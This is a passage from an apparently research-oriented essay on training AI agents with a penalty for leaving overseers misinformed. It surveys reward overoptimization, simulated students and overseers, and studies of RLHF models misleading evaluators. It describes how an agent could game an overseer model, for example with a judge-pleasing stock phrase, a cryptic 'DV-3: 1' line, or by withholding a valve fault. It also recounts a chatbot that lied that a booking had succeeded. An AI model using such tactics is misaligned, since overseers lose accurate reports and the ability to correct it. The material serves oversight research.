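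Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, since it only slows the gains. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the answers drift away from those the proxy learned from. They did not expect adversarial failure because they thought their models were too weak for it. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models, a warning that matters more for the agents of 2026.

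*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Researchers have since mostly studied when the fall happens and whether it is inevitable.

Optimising the measure doesn't always make it less accurate. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Gui and colleagues show that, for best-of-$n$ selection, which picks the candidate with the highest proxy score out of $n$, the shape depends on the average true reward at each rank of the proxy score. The best-of-$n$ curve can't change direction more often than this curve does, so if higher-ranked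 answers are better all the way to the top, adding candidates never lowers the average true reward. They also show that best-of-$n$ mostly picks answers from the top $1/n$ of the ranking. A flaw confined to the top thousandth therefore has little effect until $n$ is around 1,000, and a test with fewer candidates can't rule it out.

The amount of human data also limits how much optimisation can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for human judgement, and varied the proxy's training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over this range, a 500-fold increase in data raises that square root by only about 40%. They recommend, based on their theory, letting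 the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the data, so each doubling of the data allows only about 0.7 nats more.

This result is discouraging for an understanding penalty because records of overseers' beliefs are scarce. Even this result may be optimistic, because the stand-in for human judgement was again a program, without the errors real people make in judging what they read.

### Why many proxies work anyway

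Goodhart's law doesn't mean that training on an understanding penalty is bound to fail, since every trained system learns from some proxy and many of these systems work well. For example, OpenAI found that even best-of-4 selection significantly improved human ratings of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. Gui and colleagues looked for declines in 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models and found few, all in code generation. But their pools of answers held only 32 per question, so a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000 would appear in only about 3% of the pools.

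Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward, have been harmless. They prove that optimising a proxy with very little information about the goal can still be better than not optimising, if the designer limits the optimisation by the right amount. But under their assumptions, a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. The proof treats the values of different outcomes, or of different clusters of similar outcomes, as unrelated, which is a harsh assumption because human preferences follow patterns that a model can learn.

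Whether a proxy stays accurate depends partly on how hard developers optimise it. One option is to stop early. Khalaf and colleagues check a sample of answers against true scores, then choose the number of candidates at which the true reward peaks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting points for unfamiliar answers. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-$n$ improved and then got worse as candidates were added, while the cautious version kept improving. Early stopping with an understanding penalty would require someone to question real overseers during development, because developers can't use the overseer model to find where its own errors begin to dominate.

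A proxy also needs errors that are small and limited in size wherever training is likely to search. Some errors do no harm. Wahi points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Kwa and colleagues suggest a reward with an upper limit as one protection against heavy tails. The log-loss provides this limit because it can't go below 0, so no trick can get an agent more than a perfect score. In the water-plant example, the honest message about the valve already brought the penalty down to 0.05, so fooling the overseer model completely would reduce it by only another 0.05.

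That protection fails if the agent can easily fool the model. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic change to a prompt raised the pass rate from an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt contained more of the vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. An agent at the water plant might find a similar stock phrase that satisfies the overseer model and takes no time to write. It would then score the full 10 points, compared with 8.95 for reporting the valve honestly. If the honest report leads the overseer to halt the job, the agent gets no task reward and scores −0.05 because of the time penalty, while the phrase still scores 10. Limiting the score doesn't remove this advantage, because nearly all of it comes from the task reward that the agent keeps by not informing anyone.

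## How can an agent exploit the simulated overseer?

If the overseer model picks up facts from a report that a person would miss, the agent learns to write for the model, and it can do so without saying anything false.

At the water plant, the agent could replace the plain sentence about the drain valve with "DV-3: 1" at the end of a long status line. An overseer model that can interpret valve logs then assigns a probability of 0.95 to drain valve 3 being open, and the penalty falls to 0.05. If the line uses up time worth 0.1 points and the work goes ahead, the agent scores 9.85, compared with 8.95 for the full message. A real overseer skims past the line and still gives the open valve a probability of only 0.1, so the penalty should have been 2.30.

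A designer would want to find such gaps before training starts. Research on AI tutors offers some ways to look for them, because tutors can train on simulated students much as an agent would train on a simulated overseer.

### Fidelity and responsiveness

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, describes simulators that imitate individual students of chess, English writing and mathematics. Earlier tutoring projects, including one at ETH Zurich, had only prompted a language model to play a student.

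Yang and colleagues score each simulator on two abilities. Behavioural fidelity is how closely the simulator's response to a new problem matches the student's, including any mistakes. In chess, this is the share of positions in which the simulator picks the move the player made. Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator reaches the right answer after reading the problem, the student's wrong answer and a tutor's comment. In chess, the right answer is the move preferred by Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player.

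| Chess simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim, trained on each player's games | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with a description of the player | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, which predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Maia2 can't read comments, so its 0.27 is roughly what a simulator gets by ignoring the tutor.

Both abilities matter for an overseer model too. Fidelity would mean predicting what the overseer believes before the agent reports anything, such as the 0.1 for the open valve. Responsiveness would mean predicting how a report changes that belief. The agent can't learn from an overseer model that lacks responsiveness, because no message changes the score. If the model lacks fidelity, it may already contain facts that the real overseer doesn't know, so the agent has no reason to report them.

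The table's chess comparison with GPT-5.4 is uneven because the trained simulators received Maia2's list of likely moves as part of their input and GPT-5.4 did not. Maia2 scores 0.45 by itself, so the list could explain much of the gap in fidelity. The gap was much smaller in mathematics (0.64 against 0.61) and English writing (0.56 against 0.51), where both systems received identical prompts.

### A student who always gets the point

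A bigger problem with using the responsiveness score on an overseer model is that it measures whether the simulator reaches the right answer, and a real student often wouldn't reach it.

The chess games come from Lichess, a public website that records moves but no coaching. Language models wrote the tutor's comments afterwards using Stockfish's analysis, so no player in the data read them. The training data pairs each comment with Stockfish's preferred move. The simulators therefore learned that advice leads to the best move, regardless of who receives it. They needed few examples to learn this. Responsiveness was 0.17 when Yang and colleagues left these records out of the first stage of training, and 0.83 when the records made up 2.5% of the data.

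Yang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that educational tests that offer help along the way also score learners against a correct answer. They also argue that training a tutor requires measuring whether its guidance moved the student in the intended direction. Collecting real students' reactions to every comment would be expensive, they add, but future datasets could include these reactions.

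That's reasonable for a tutor, but a perfect overseer model would not score 1.0 on this test, because it would fail wherever the real overseer fails. If real overseers understood 60 of 100 reports and the model understood 91, the agent would earn credit for at least 31 reports that real overseers did not understand. Training would favour those reports whenever they were easier to write or less likely to get the job halted.

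Responsiveness also depended on how much of the answer the tutor's comment revealed. When the tutor explained the mistake and named the better move, StudentSim played that move 99.6% of the time. When the tutor only asked leading questions, StudentSim played the better move 76% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 52% of the time. In one endgame, a player had pushed a pawn, and the tutor asked the player to compare this with a queen check from the queenside. StudentSim found the right check, while GPT-5.4 gave check from the other side. Yang and colleagues count this as a success for StudentSim, but the player might well have made the same mistake as GPT-5.4, in which case GPT-5.4 simulated that player better.

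All the comments in the test were also written to steer the student towards the right answer. The scores therefore don't show how the simulators respond to wrong or garbled comments, which training might happen to produce. A test for an overseer model would have to give real people both good and bad reports, then check whether the model's beliefs change in the same cases as the people's do.

### Training a tutor on the simulator

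Yang and colleagues went on to train a chess tutor with a simulated student as the source of reward. Each round starts from a position in which a real player made a bad move. The tutor, a language model with 8 billion parameters, writes several comments on the move. The simulated student reads each comment and picks a new move, and Stockfish scores both the old move and the new one. The reward is

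$$\tanh\left(\frac{q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}}{500}\right)$$

where $q$ is Stockfish's score in hundredths of a pawn, and the difference cannot exceed 1,500 in either direction. An improvement worth five pawns earns 0.76, and an illegal move earns −1. The simulated student stays fixed throughout.

The study compared three tutors that started from the same model. One had no reinforcement learning, one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and one trained with a version of StudentSim built from many players' data, so that the tutor wouldn't adapt to one person's quirks. Eight competitive chess players then rated the tutors' comments without knowing which tutor had written them. Their ratings were not used in training.

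| Tutor | Comments with no seriously misleading error | Teaching quality (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim reward | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The evidence that an unlifelike simulator makes a tutor less truthful is thin. The rates of 75.7% and 71.6% correspond to 56 and 53 acceptable comments out of only 74 annotations, and a difference of three could easily be chance. Among the three strongest raters the gap was wider, at 21 against 17 out of 30, but that is still only four comments. The annotations also covered just 30 positions, and several raters often judged the same one, so the sample is effectively smaller than 74.

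StudentSim's lead is harder to attribute to chance, with 67 acceptable comments out of 74. But Yang and colleagues also multiplied its score for the move by two factors between 0 and 1 that the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. The first falls when the comment departs from a Socratic style (teaching by asking questions). The second falls when a detector finds that the comment misdescribes the board, for instance by naming a piece that isn't there. If the detector's average probability of an error is 0.3, this second factor is $e^{-3 \times 0.3} = 0.41$, and the tutor loses more than half its reward even if the simulated student finds the best move.

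The StudentSim tutor's largest gains were in the raters' scores for accuracy, which count misleading errors, and for "fit" with a student who prefers Socratic teaching. These factors reward both qualities. The tutor led the GPT-5.4 tutor by 0.23 points on a five-point scale for teaching quality, which neither factor targets directly.

Yang and colleagues count the two factors as a benefit of training a simulator, because both rely on reading the simulator's internal activations, and GPT-5.4's developer doesn't expose that model's activations. However, they trained the error detector on labels from a rule-based chess checker and from GPT-5.4 itself, and they could have applied similar checks to the text of the other tutor's comments. Without that comparison, or a tutor trained on StudentSim with the factors removed, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the simulator. Most of it may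 have come from checking the tutor's comments directly against the facts, which would be useful to know when designing an understanding penalty.

Multiplying the factors together can also make a false comment score higher than an accurate one. If a comment leads the simulated student to a worse move, the score is negative, and misdescribing the board brings it closer to zero. A designer who copied this method for overseers would do better to subtract a separate penalty for false statements.

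### A reader who is too capable

If training with GPT-5.4 did make the tutor less accurate, one hypothesis is that GPT-5.4 was too good at understanding flawed comments. The reward depends only on the simulated student's new move. Suppose a comment names the wrong square, but the student works out what the tutor meant and plays the right move anyway. The tutor gets full reward, and nothing in training corrects the error. A weaker student would have been confused, and the tutor would have lost reward.

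Suppose real players find the right move 70% of the time after a clear comment and 30% after a garbled one, while a stronger simulated student finds it 95% and 90% of the time. Clarity is then worth 40 percentage points with real players but only 5 in training, so the tutor would give it up for any other advantage worth more than 5 points.

The StudentSim results don't establish this hypothesis, and one of them counts against it. StudentSim was more responsive than GPT-5.4, and its training taught it to answer comments with the best move, so it may be more likely to find that move even when a comment contains errors. If so, the tutor stayed accurate because of the factor that penalised misdescriptions, not because of the simulator. To test this, someone could plant errors in good comments and count how often GPT-5.4, StudentSim and real players still find the right move.

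The same issue would arise with simulated overseers. A developer would probably build one from a strong language model, since weak models handle long technical reports badly. But a strong model contains a lot of knowledge that the real overseer lacks, and it doesn't get tired. The developer would have to make it miss what a particular person would miss through ignorance or inattention. GPT-5.4's fidelity of 0.23 in chess suggests that describing the person in a prompt isn't enough.

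### When people share the weakness

A trick that works on a simulated evaluator may also work on real ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. Their models had only 7 billion parameters and are now far out of date, but few experiments have measured the effect on human judgement so directly.

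In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they first watched how people checked code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the simulated evaluator approved any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

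| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. The evaluators were still trying, since they spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The code had also become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. In the reading task, the model got better at making up evidence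 that people found convincing.

The two-test rule simulated human evaluators well. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness. When the rule's approval rose during training, people would generally have approved too, so the fault was in rewarding approval at all.

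An understanding penalty would lower the agent's reward when someone wrongly believes that a program works, but only if the overseer model predicts that belief. A model that is too capable would detect the bug in the tangled code and predict an accurate belief instead, so the penalty would stay low even though the real evaluator approved the program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and people approved wrong outputs far less often than after training on the simulated evaluators. Their confidence also became better calibrated on programs. In the reading task, however, the arguments were often unconvincing, and readers tended to say they were unsure. Rewarding correctness alone did little to help people recognise correct answers, and an understanding penalty aims to provide that help.

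The study has weaknesses. Only ten people judged the programs, and a test of whether individual evaluators got worse at this barely reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.049). The time limits were short, and Wen and colleagues note that more capable evaluators might have done better. Some later evidence points the same way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) lists studies in which models changed their stance under argument or agreed with both sides of a moral conflict, depending on who was asking. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. These cases suggest that models trained on human feedback still tend to please people at the expense of accuracy, but they don't show how much worse people become at spotting errors.

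### A few gullible users

An agent can also exploit an overseer model that is accurate for nearly everyone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one version, the users wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but 2% gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise those 2% from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible.

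The simple training method started from a model with safety training and found new behaviour only by random sampling, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in most settings. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and one trained on users of whom 2% were exploitable.

An average fidelity score would also miss such a group. If an overseer model is completely wrong about 2% of overseers and right about the rest, its average accuracy is still 98%. Designers would need to check the model's fidelity for individual overseers, particularly the ones it predicts worst. StudentSim's fidelity varied considerably between players, ranging from 0.46 to 0.62 in one experiment with three players.

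Personalised simulators could make the problem worse. Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained on paid raters usually has no information about the person who will judge it, so it can't target individuals. But an agent in a company may work for the same few people every day. If it trains on a separate, accurate simulator of each one, it can practise exploiting each person's blind spots. Yang and colleagues avoided this by training their tutor on the pooled simulator, but lost the detail that made the individual simulators faithful.

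Another of the experiments is closer to overseeing an agent. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch because it requires no false statement about the booking.

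An understanding penalty would have lowered the chatbot's reward for the original lie. It would penalize the other tactic only if the designer had thought to ask the simulated user whether the chatbot had tried and failed to book.

All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made them exploitable. The results show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers did not run the experiment on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems.

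### Does the model have to be exact?

Nobody could build an overseer model that matches a person perfectly. Lang and Forré (2025) prove in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a model can differ from the real person and still be good enough for a related purpose, inferring what a person values from ratings based on mistaken beliefs.

The method assumes that a person rates a piece of work by adding up the features they believe it has, each weighted by how much they like it. For example, someone might rate a plain, valid program at 1 and another valid program at −4 because they notice a security hole in it, so the hole's weight must be −5. They also rate a third program at 1, but miss its security hole. A system that knows about the hole, and knows that the person missed it, can work out that the program's value to them is really −4. If the person had never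 noticed any security hole, their ratings would fit any weight for holes, including a positive one.

In Lang and Forré's notation, $v$ is the list of weights. $\Lambda v$ gives the true value of everything the AI might do, based on the features that are really present, and $\mathcal{E} v$ gives the person's ratings, based on the features they believe are present. A second model, written with hats, covers the person's true belief model if for every permitted $v$ there is some permitted $\hat v$ with

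$$\hat\Lambda \hat v = \Lambda v \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{\mathcal{E}} \hat v = \mathcal{E} v$$

The covering model can use completely different features, and many more of them, as long as it can reproduce the same true values and ratings together. Lang and Forré prove that if the model is also complete, meaning that the ratings uniquely determine the true values, then any weights that fit the ratings give the correct true values.

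One proposal is to use the internal activations of a large language model as the features. Three conditions would be enough for this to work. First, a linear formula translates the activations into the person's own concepts, which research on the internals of language models gives some support for. Second, the person's beliefs are varied enough to make the model complete, which requires the person to notice every kind of bad feature at least some of the time. Third, when the person overlooks a feature, the corresponding activations leave it out too.

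Lang and Forré call this last condition the most speculative part of their proposal. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it, but have tested neither idea. A model can imitate a person in what it writes while its activations still encode what the person missed.

An understanding penalty should be better at catching an agent that withholds information than one that makes a true statement only the overseer model can decipher. When information is missing, a stronger reader has no advantage over a person. For example, if the water-plant agent says nothing about the valve and no other clue reaches the overseer, even a very capable overseer model can't infer that the valve is open.

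Covering gives the model more freedom in how it represents beliefs, but the model must still match the person exactly wherever the person's ratings depend on those beliefs. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version of the theorem to future work, so there is no guarantee yet that a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the result.

Their scheme also uses the belief model differently, to interpret ratings that people have already given. The agent then trains on a value calculated from what it actually did. At that stage, the agent gains nothing by exploiting errors in the belief model, though it could still exploit errors in the calculated value. Under an understanding penalty, however, the agent can learn to exploit any error in the predicted beliefs.

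## How can measured beliefs improve without understanding?

An overseer can pass a test by repeating what the agent said. For a plain fact, that is often enough. If the agent at the water plant reports that the drain valve is open, and the overseer then answers that it's open, the report has served its purpose. But overseers also have to make judgements, such as whether tonight's schedule is safe to run, and an overseer who answers those questions correctly may still be relying entirely on the agent.

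Suppose the agent's verdict on the schedule is right on 95 nights out of 100. An overseer who reads only the verdict, and believes it with 95% confidence, has an average log-loss of 0.20, compared with 0.69 for someone who guesses at even odds. Yet this overseer will approve every bad schedule that the agent calls safe. A perfectly faithful model of the overseer wouldn't help, because the real overseer would give the same answers. The weakness is that the read-out covers the overseer's answer but not the reasons for it.

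### A tutor that gives away the answer

The clearest experiment on this comes from mathematics tutoring. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to tutor a simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve only about a quarter of the problems by itself. Tutor and student talk for up to 16 turns. The student then writes eight full solutions to the same problem, with the conversation still in view. The tutor's reward is

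$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1)$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of those solutions that are correct. Language models acting as judges also read the conversation. If they all accept the teaching, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 and the tutor keeps its full reward. If any of them rejects it, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 0 and the tutor loses $\lambda$. One judging prompt covers whether the tutor gave away the solution, and the other covers style, for instance whether the tutor's messages are too long.

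| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leak the solution | Teaching-quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Judges' verdict only, no reward for solutions | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

The teaching-quality score comes from a separate model that rates how well a tutor's messages guide the student. It played no part in training.

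With $\lambda$ at 0, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer. The student's solve rate after the conversation was about 61%, close to the 66% of these problems that the tutor's starting model solves alone, as one would expect if the student mostly copies. Judged by solve rate alone, this tutor was the best of the six, but it had the worst teaching score.

### What the judges fix, and what they don't

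The penalty fixed the crude version of the problem. With the penalty weight at $\lambda = 1.5$, the tutor leaked far less often than before training, and its students still gained almost twice as much as the untrained tutor's.

A large penalty removes the obvious leaks but still leaves a reward for those that the judges usually miss. Suppose telling the student the answer raises the student's success rate from 50% to 90%. If the judges always notice, telling earns $0.9 - \lambda$ and teaching earns 0.5, so teaching earns more when the penalty $\lambda$ is above 0.4. If the judges notice only a fraction $q$ of the time, telling earns $0.9 - q\lambda$ on average. With $\lambda$ at 1.5, telling still earns more than teaching whenever $q$ is below about 27%.

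The judges' verdict is a new proxy, and a tutor can score well on it without helping students. The tutor in the last row of the table, trained without the solve-rate reward, scored nearly as high on teaching quality as the best tutor in the table, but its students gained less than the untrained tutor's.

In one conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print as an example of good guidance, a tutor trained with $\lambda = 0.75$ gives away an answer while appearing to teach. A student has pressed the square-root key on a calculator instead of the square key and got 9. The tutor says that the correct answer would have been 81, then adds, "But remember, we're not giving the answer away". The student answers 81, and the tutor congratulates the student on having worked it out alone. The answer is also wrong, because the number on the calculator was 81 and its square is 6,561. The solve-rate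 term would therefore have prevented the reward here, but if the tutor had given away the correct answer, only the judges could have prevented it.

The leak rates also depend on the judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a different model as judge in the final test, which guards against a tutor that has learned one model's quirks. But they kept the same instructions, so the test would not reveal a gap in them. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) later tested the same untrained tutor with another judge, which also objected if the tutor left the student only trivial work. The tutor handed over the solution in 93% of conversations, compared with 29.3% in the 2025 study. The tutor trained in that study did so in 83%. The conversations were longer and the problems differed, so the judge may not explain the whole gap. How to interpret the 83% also depends on the $\lambda$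 used to train that version, since the original leak rates ranged from 5.4% to 89.5%.

The teaching-quality score was useful because nobody had trained against it, but it is a limited measure of learning. LearnLM 2.0, a proprietary tutoring model, had the highest score at 6.8, but its students gained only 4.3 points. The score also depended on which conversations the researchers applied it to. On a benchmark where the tutor writes a single reply in someone else's conversation, the tutor trained with $\lambda$ at 0 did slightly better than the untrained one. On one measure, its replies beat human teachers' replies 39% of the time, compared with 37% for the untrained tutor. Its tendency to give away answers showed up only when the researchers scored its own conversations.

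### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

Schools have an old answer to copying, which is to set a different problem in the exam and take away the notes. Macina and colleagues built both into the reward. The simulated student tries a variant of the tutored problem, with new numbers or a new story but the same method of solution. It sees only its own side of the conversation, because the training procedure replaces everything the tutor said with a placeholder. The score is the improvement as a share of what was possible,

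$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

so a student who goes from 25% to 40% scores $0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2$. If the student gets worse, the score is the plain difference.

By this measure, training the 2025 tutor did not help its students on new problems. They scored 0.13, against 0.14 for the untrained model's students. On the tutored problem, they scored 0.22 against 0.18. These differences are small, but they are consistent with training that rewarded success only on the tutored problem.

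The new test didn't end the leaking by itself. Macina and colleagues also added two conditions, which they call gates. A tutor gets a fixed penalty instead of its score if a judge finds that it said something false or handed over the solution. To see which parts mattered, they trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter tutor, each with one part removed.

| Version | Score on a new problem | Conversations that hand over the solution | Wins against human teachers' replies |
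|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Same problem instead of a new one | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

A fourth version left the tutor's words visible, but 40% of its conversations broke off early, so its figures are hard to interpret.

Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, and measured learning hardly changed. Macina and colleagues report that the student scored about the same whether it worked out the answer or copied it. This is probably because the placeholder hides only the tutor's words, so the student can still repeat the tutor's working in its own words. Telling the student the answer no longer scored higher than teaching, but it didn't score lower either, so training didn't discourage it.

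The result also reflects the fact that a simulated student's weights never change, so anything it "learns" is text it can still see. A person who copies out a method may perform very differently a week later from a person who grasps it, but for this student copying and grasping look almost alike. The comparison used one model size and a single training run per version, so the percentages could shift in a repeat. But the score did a poor job of separating even very different tutors. Apart from a few weak or malfunctioning models, all the tutors Macina and colleagues tested scored between 0.19 and 0.29.

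Training also removed a useful behavior that the test didn't cover. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before, but it stopped asking them to work independently. Working independently helps students over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one. An understanding penalty that quizzes the overseer after every report would create a similar bias. The agent would have a reason to prepare the overseer for tonight's questions, but not to help the overseer get better at checking schedules over the coming months.

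### Predicting what a system will do

Another way to measure understanding is to ask people to predict what the system will do. A system is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, and researchers have long judged explanations by how much they improve those predictions. This measure suits oversight because an overseer who can predict an agent's actions knows when to step in.

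A trivial explanation can invalidate the measurement. If a model classifies a review as negative and explains, "I chose negative because the review is negative", a reader can predict the output perfectly without learning anything about how the model works. This is called label leakage, and it is the same failure as a tutor stating the answer. To correct for it, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a language model as the reader and had it predict another model's outputs from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counted as leaking if the reader could predict the output from it alone. They then measured how much adding the explanation to the input improved the reader's predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and took the unweighted average of the two results.

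Here is an invented case with 100 explanations.

| | 90 leaking explanations | 10 non-leaking explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from the input alone | 70 | 7 |
| Correct from input and explanation | 90 | 5 |
| Change | +22.2 points | −20 points |

Overall accuracy rises from 77% to 95%, but the adjusted score is only $(22.2 - 20)/2 = 1.1$ points, because the explanations that didn't give away the answer mostly misled the reader.

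Real figures can be just as lopsided. For one model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the reader's accuracy with explanations was 99.97%, but the adjusted score was only 4.34 points, plus or minus about 4. Explanations written by people scored 4.31. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. They estimate that human explanations leak about 97% of the time on that task, since it's hard to explain a decision without hinting at it.

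The correction makes the score a better measure, but it is a poor training target because leaking explanations still earn credit within their own group. In the invented case, if the ten non-leaking explanations had been useless instead of misleading, the score would have been 11.1 points, all from giving away answers. An agent trained on the adjusted score could reach that level by stating its output in almost every explanation and writing something harmless in the rest.

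Hase and colleagues tried training explanations for simulatability, with a separate penalty whenever the reader could guess the output from the explanation alone. In the more stable of their two methods, leakage fell, in one case from 86% to 75%. Only one of the four changes in adjusted score was statistically significant. That score rose from −15.8 to −10.1, which means the explanations still did more harm than good. The models were small by today's standards, and the result mainly shows that penalising leakage doesn't automatically produce informative explanations.

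Asking people whether an explanation is good doesn't avoid the problem either. When crowd workers rated the explanations on a five-point scale, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. The adjusted score had no clear relationship with the ratings. A read-out based on overseers' own ratings of how well they understood a report could easily reward giving away the answer too.

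Later tests avoid the simplest leak by asking about a different case. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the reader sees a model's original question and answer, then predicts its answer to a new question about the same material, once without the model's explanation and once with it. An explanation that only restates the original answer adds nothing, because the reader already has that answer. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after test with both people and language models as readers.

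### Readers who don't need the explanation

A reader may also predict the system well by ignoring the explanation and doing the task themselves. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that it's hard to make sure people use an explanation rather than their knowledge of the world. It also cites a 2023 finding that models' self-explanations convinced people, but that how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model.

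In a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) measured this shortcut in automated tests. They had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. They picked test cases that the classifier got right half the time, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would match the classifier 50% of the time.

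On several datasets, readers matched the classifier's answers more than 70% of the time when they had only the category names, with no explanations or examples of its decisions. The classifier was wrong on half the cases, so even if readers matched all its correct answers, they must also have predicted at least 40% of its mistakes ($0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$). The cases it got wrong evidently confused readers too.

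Adding explanations usually raised the scores slightly, and helped most where the categories were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. In one comparison, one method described the classifier's idea of a dentist with relevant words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used irrelevant words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Readers scored 0.712 with both. Telling the reader to imitate the classifier, even when the two disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

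Poché and colleagues say that this doesn't prove readers ignore explanations. One of the four readers they kept for the comparison behaved differently from the rest. None of the four had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning, so stronger readers might do better.

The usual remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the reader has to learn from the examples and explanations to solve the task. To test this remedy, the researchers deliberately invented an empty explanation, which consists only of the name of the category the classifier chose, such as "surgeon". This doesn't explain how the classifier decides, but it shows the reader which label stands for which category. Of the methods tested with the category names hidden, this one performed best. The others all described the classifier in terms of higher-level concepts.

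Designers of an understanding penalty could test for both shortcuts with simple checks. They could give the overseer model a blank report and drop the questions it still answers correctly. They could also give it a report containing only the agent's verdicts. If it scores as well with that as with a full report, the test can't distinguish an overseer that understands from one that just accepts the agent's verdicts. Designers could run both checks before training and again afterwards, since a question that was hard to answer from a bare verdict may become easy once the agent has learned what the test covers.

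### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

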